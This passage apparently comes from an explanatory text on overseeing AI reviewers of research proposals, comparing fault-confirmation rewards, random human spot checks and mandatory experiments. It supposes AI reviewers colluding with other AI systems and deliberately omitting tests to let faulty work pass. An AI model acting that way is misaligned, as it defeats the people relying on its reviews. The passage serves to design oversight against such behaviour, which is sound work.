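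Rewarding an AI reviewer for each fault that an experiment confirms gives it more reason to report the faults it notices, but doesn't help it notice faults it can't detect. The reward also works only if someone runs the experiments, because a second AI reviewer asked to confirm the faults could miss the same ones or collude with the same AIs.

People's blind spots differ at least partly from those of models, and people have no stake in collusion between two AI systems. But they can check only a sample of proposals. If five faulty proposals have been approved and a person examines a random 10% of all approved proposals, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty proposal is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the person must still recognise the fault. Spot checks are therefore better at exposing a reviewer that often passes bad work than at stopping one particular proposal.

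Experiments are the strongest safeguard because a training run gives the same score whether or not the reviewer was honest, provided that neither the proposer nor the reviewer runs it or keeps the logs. But a reviewer can still influence which experiments are run. If it never mentions forum posts, whether by mistake or on purpose, nobody may run the control that discounts correctly labelled posts. The approver can rely less on the reviewer by requiring some tests for every proposal, such as a matched control, a retuned baseline and a breakdown of the affected examples by source. For the weighting rule, that breakdown would have shown that most of the discounted examples came from forums, even if every reviewer had missed it.
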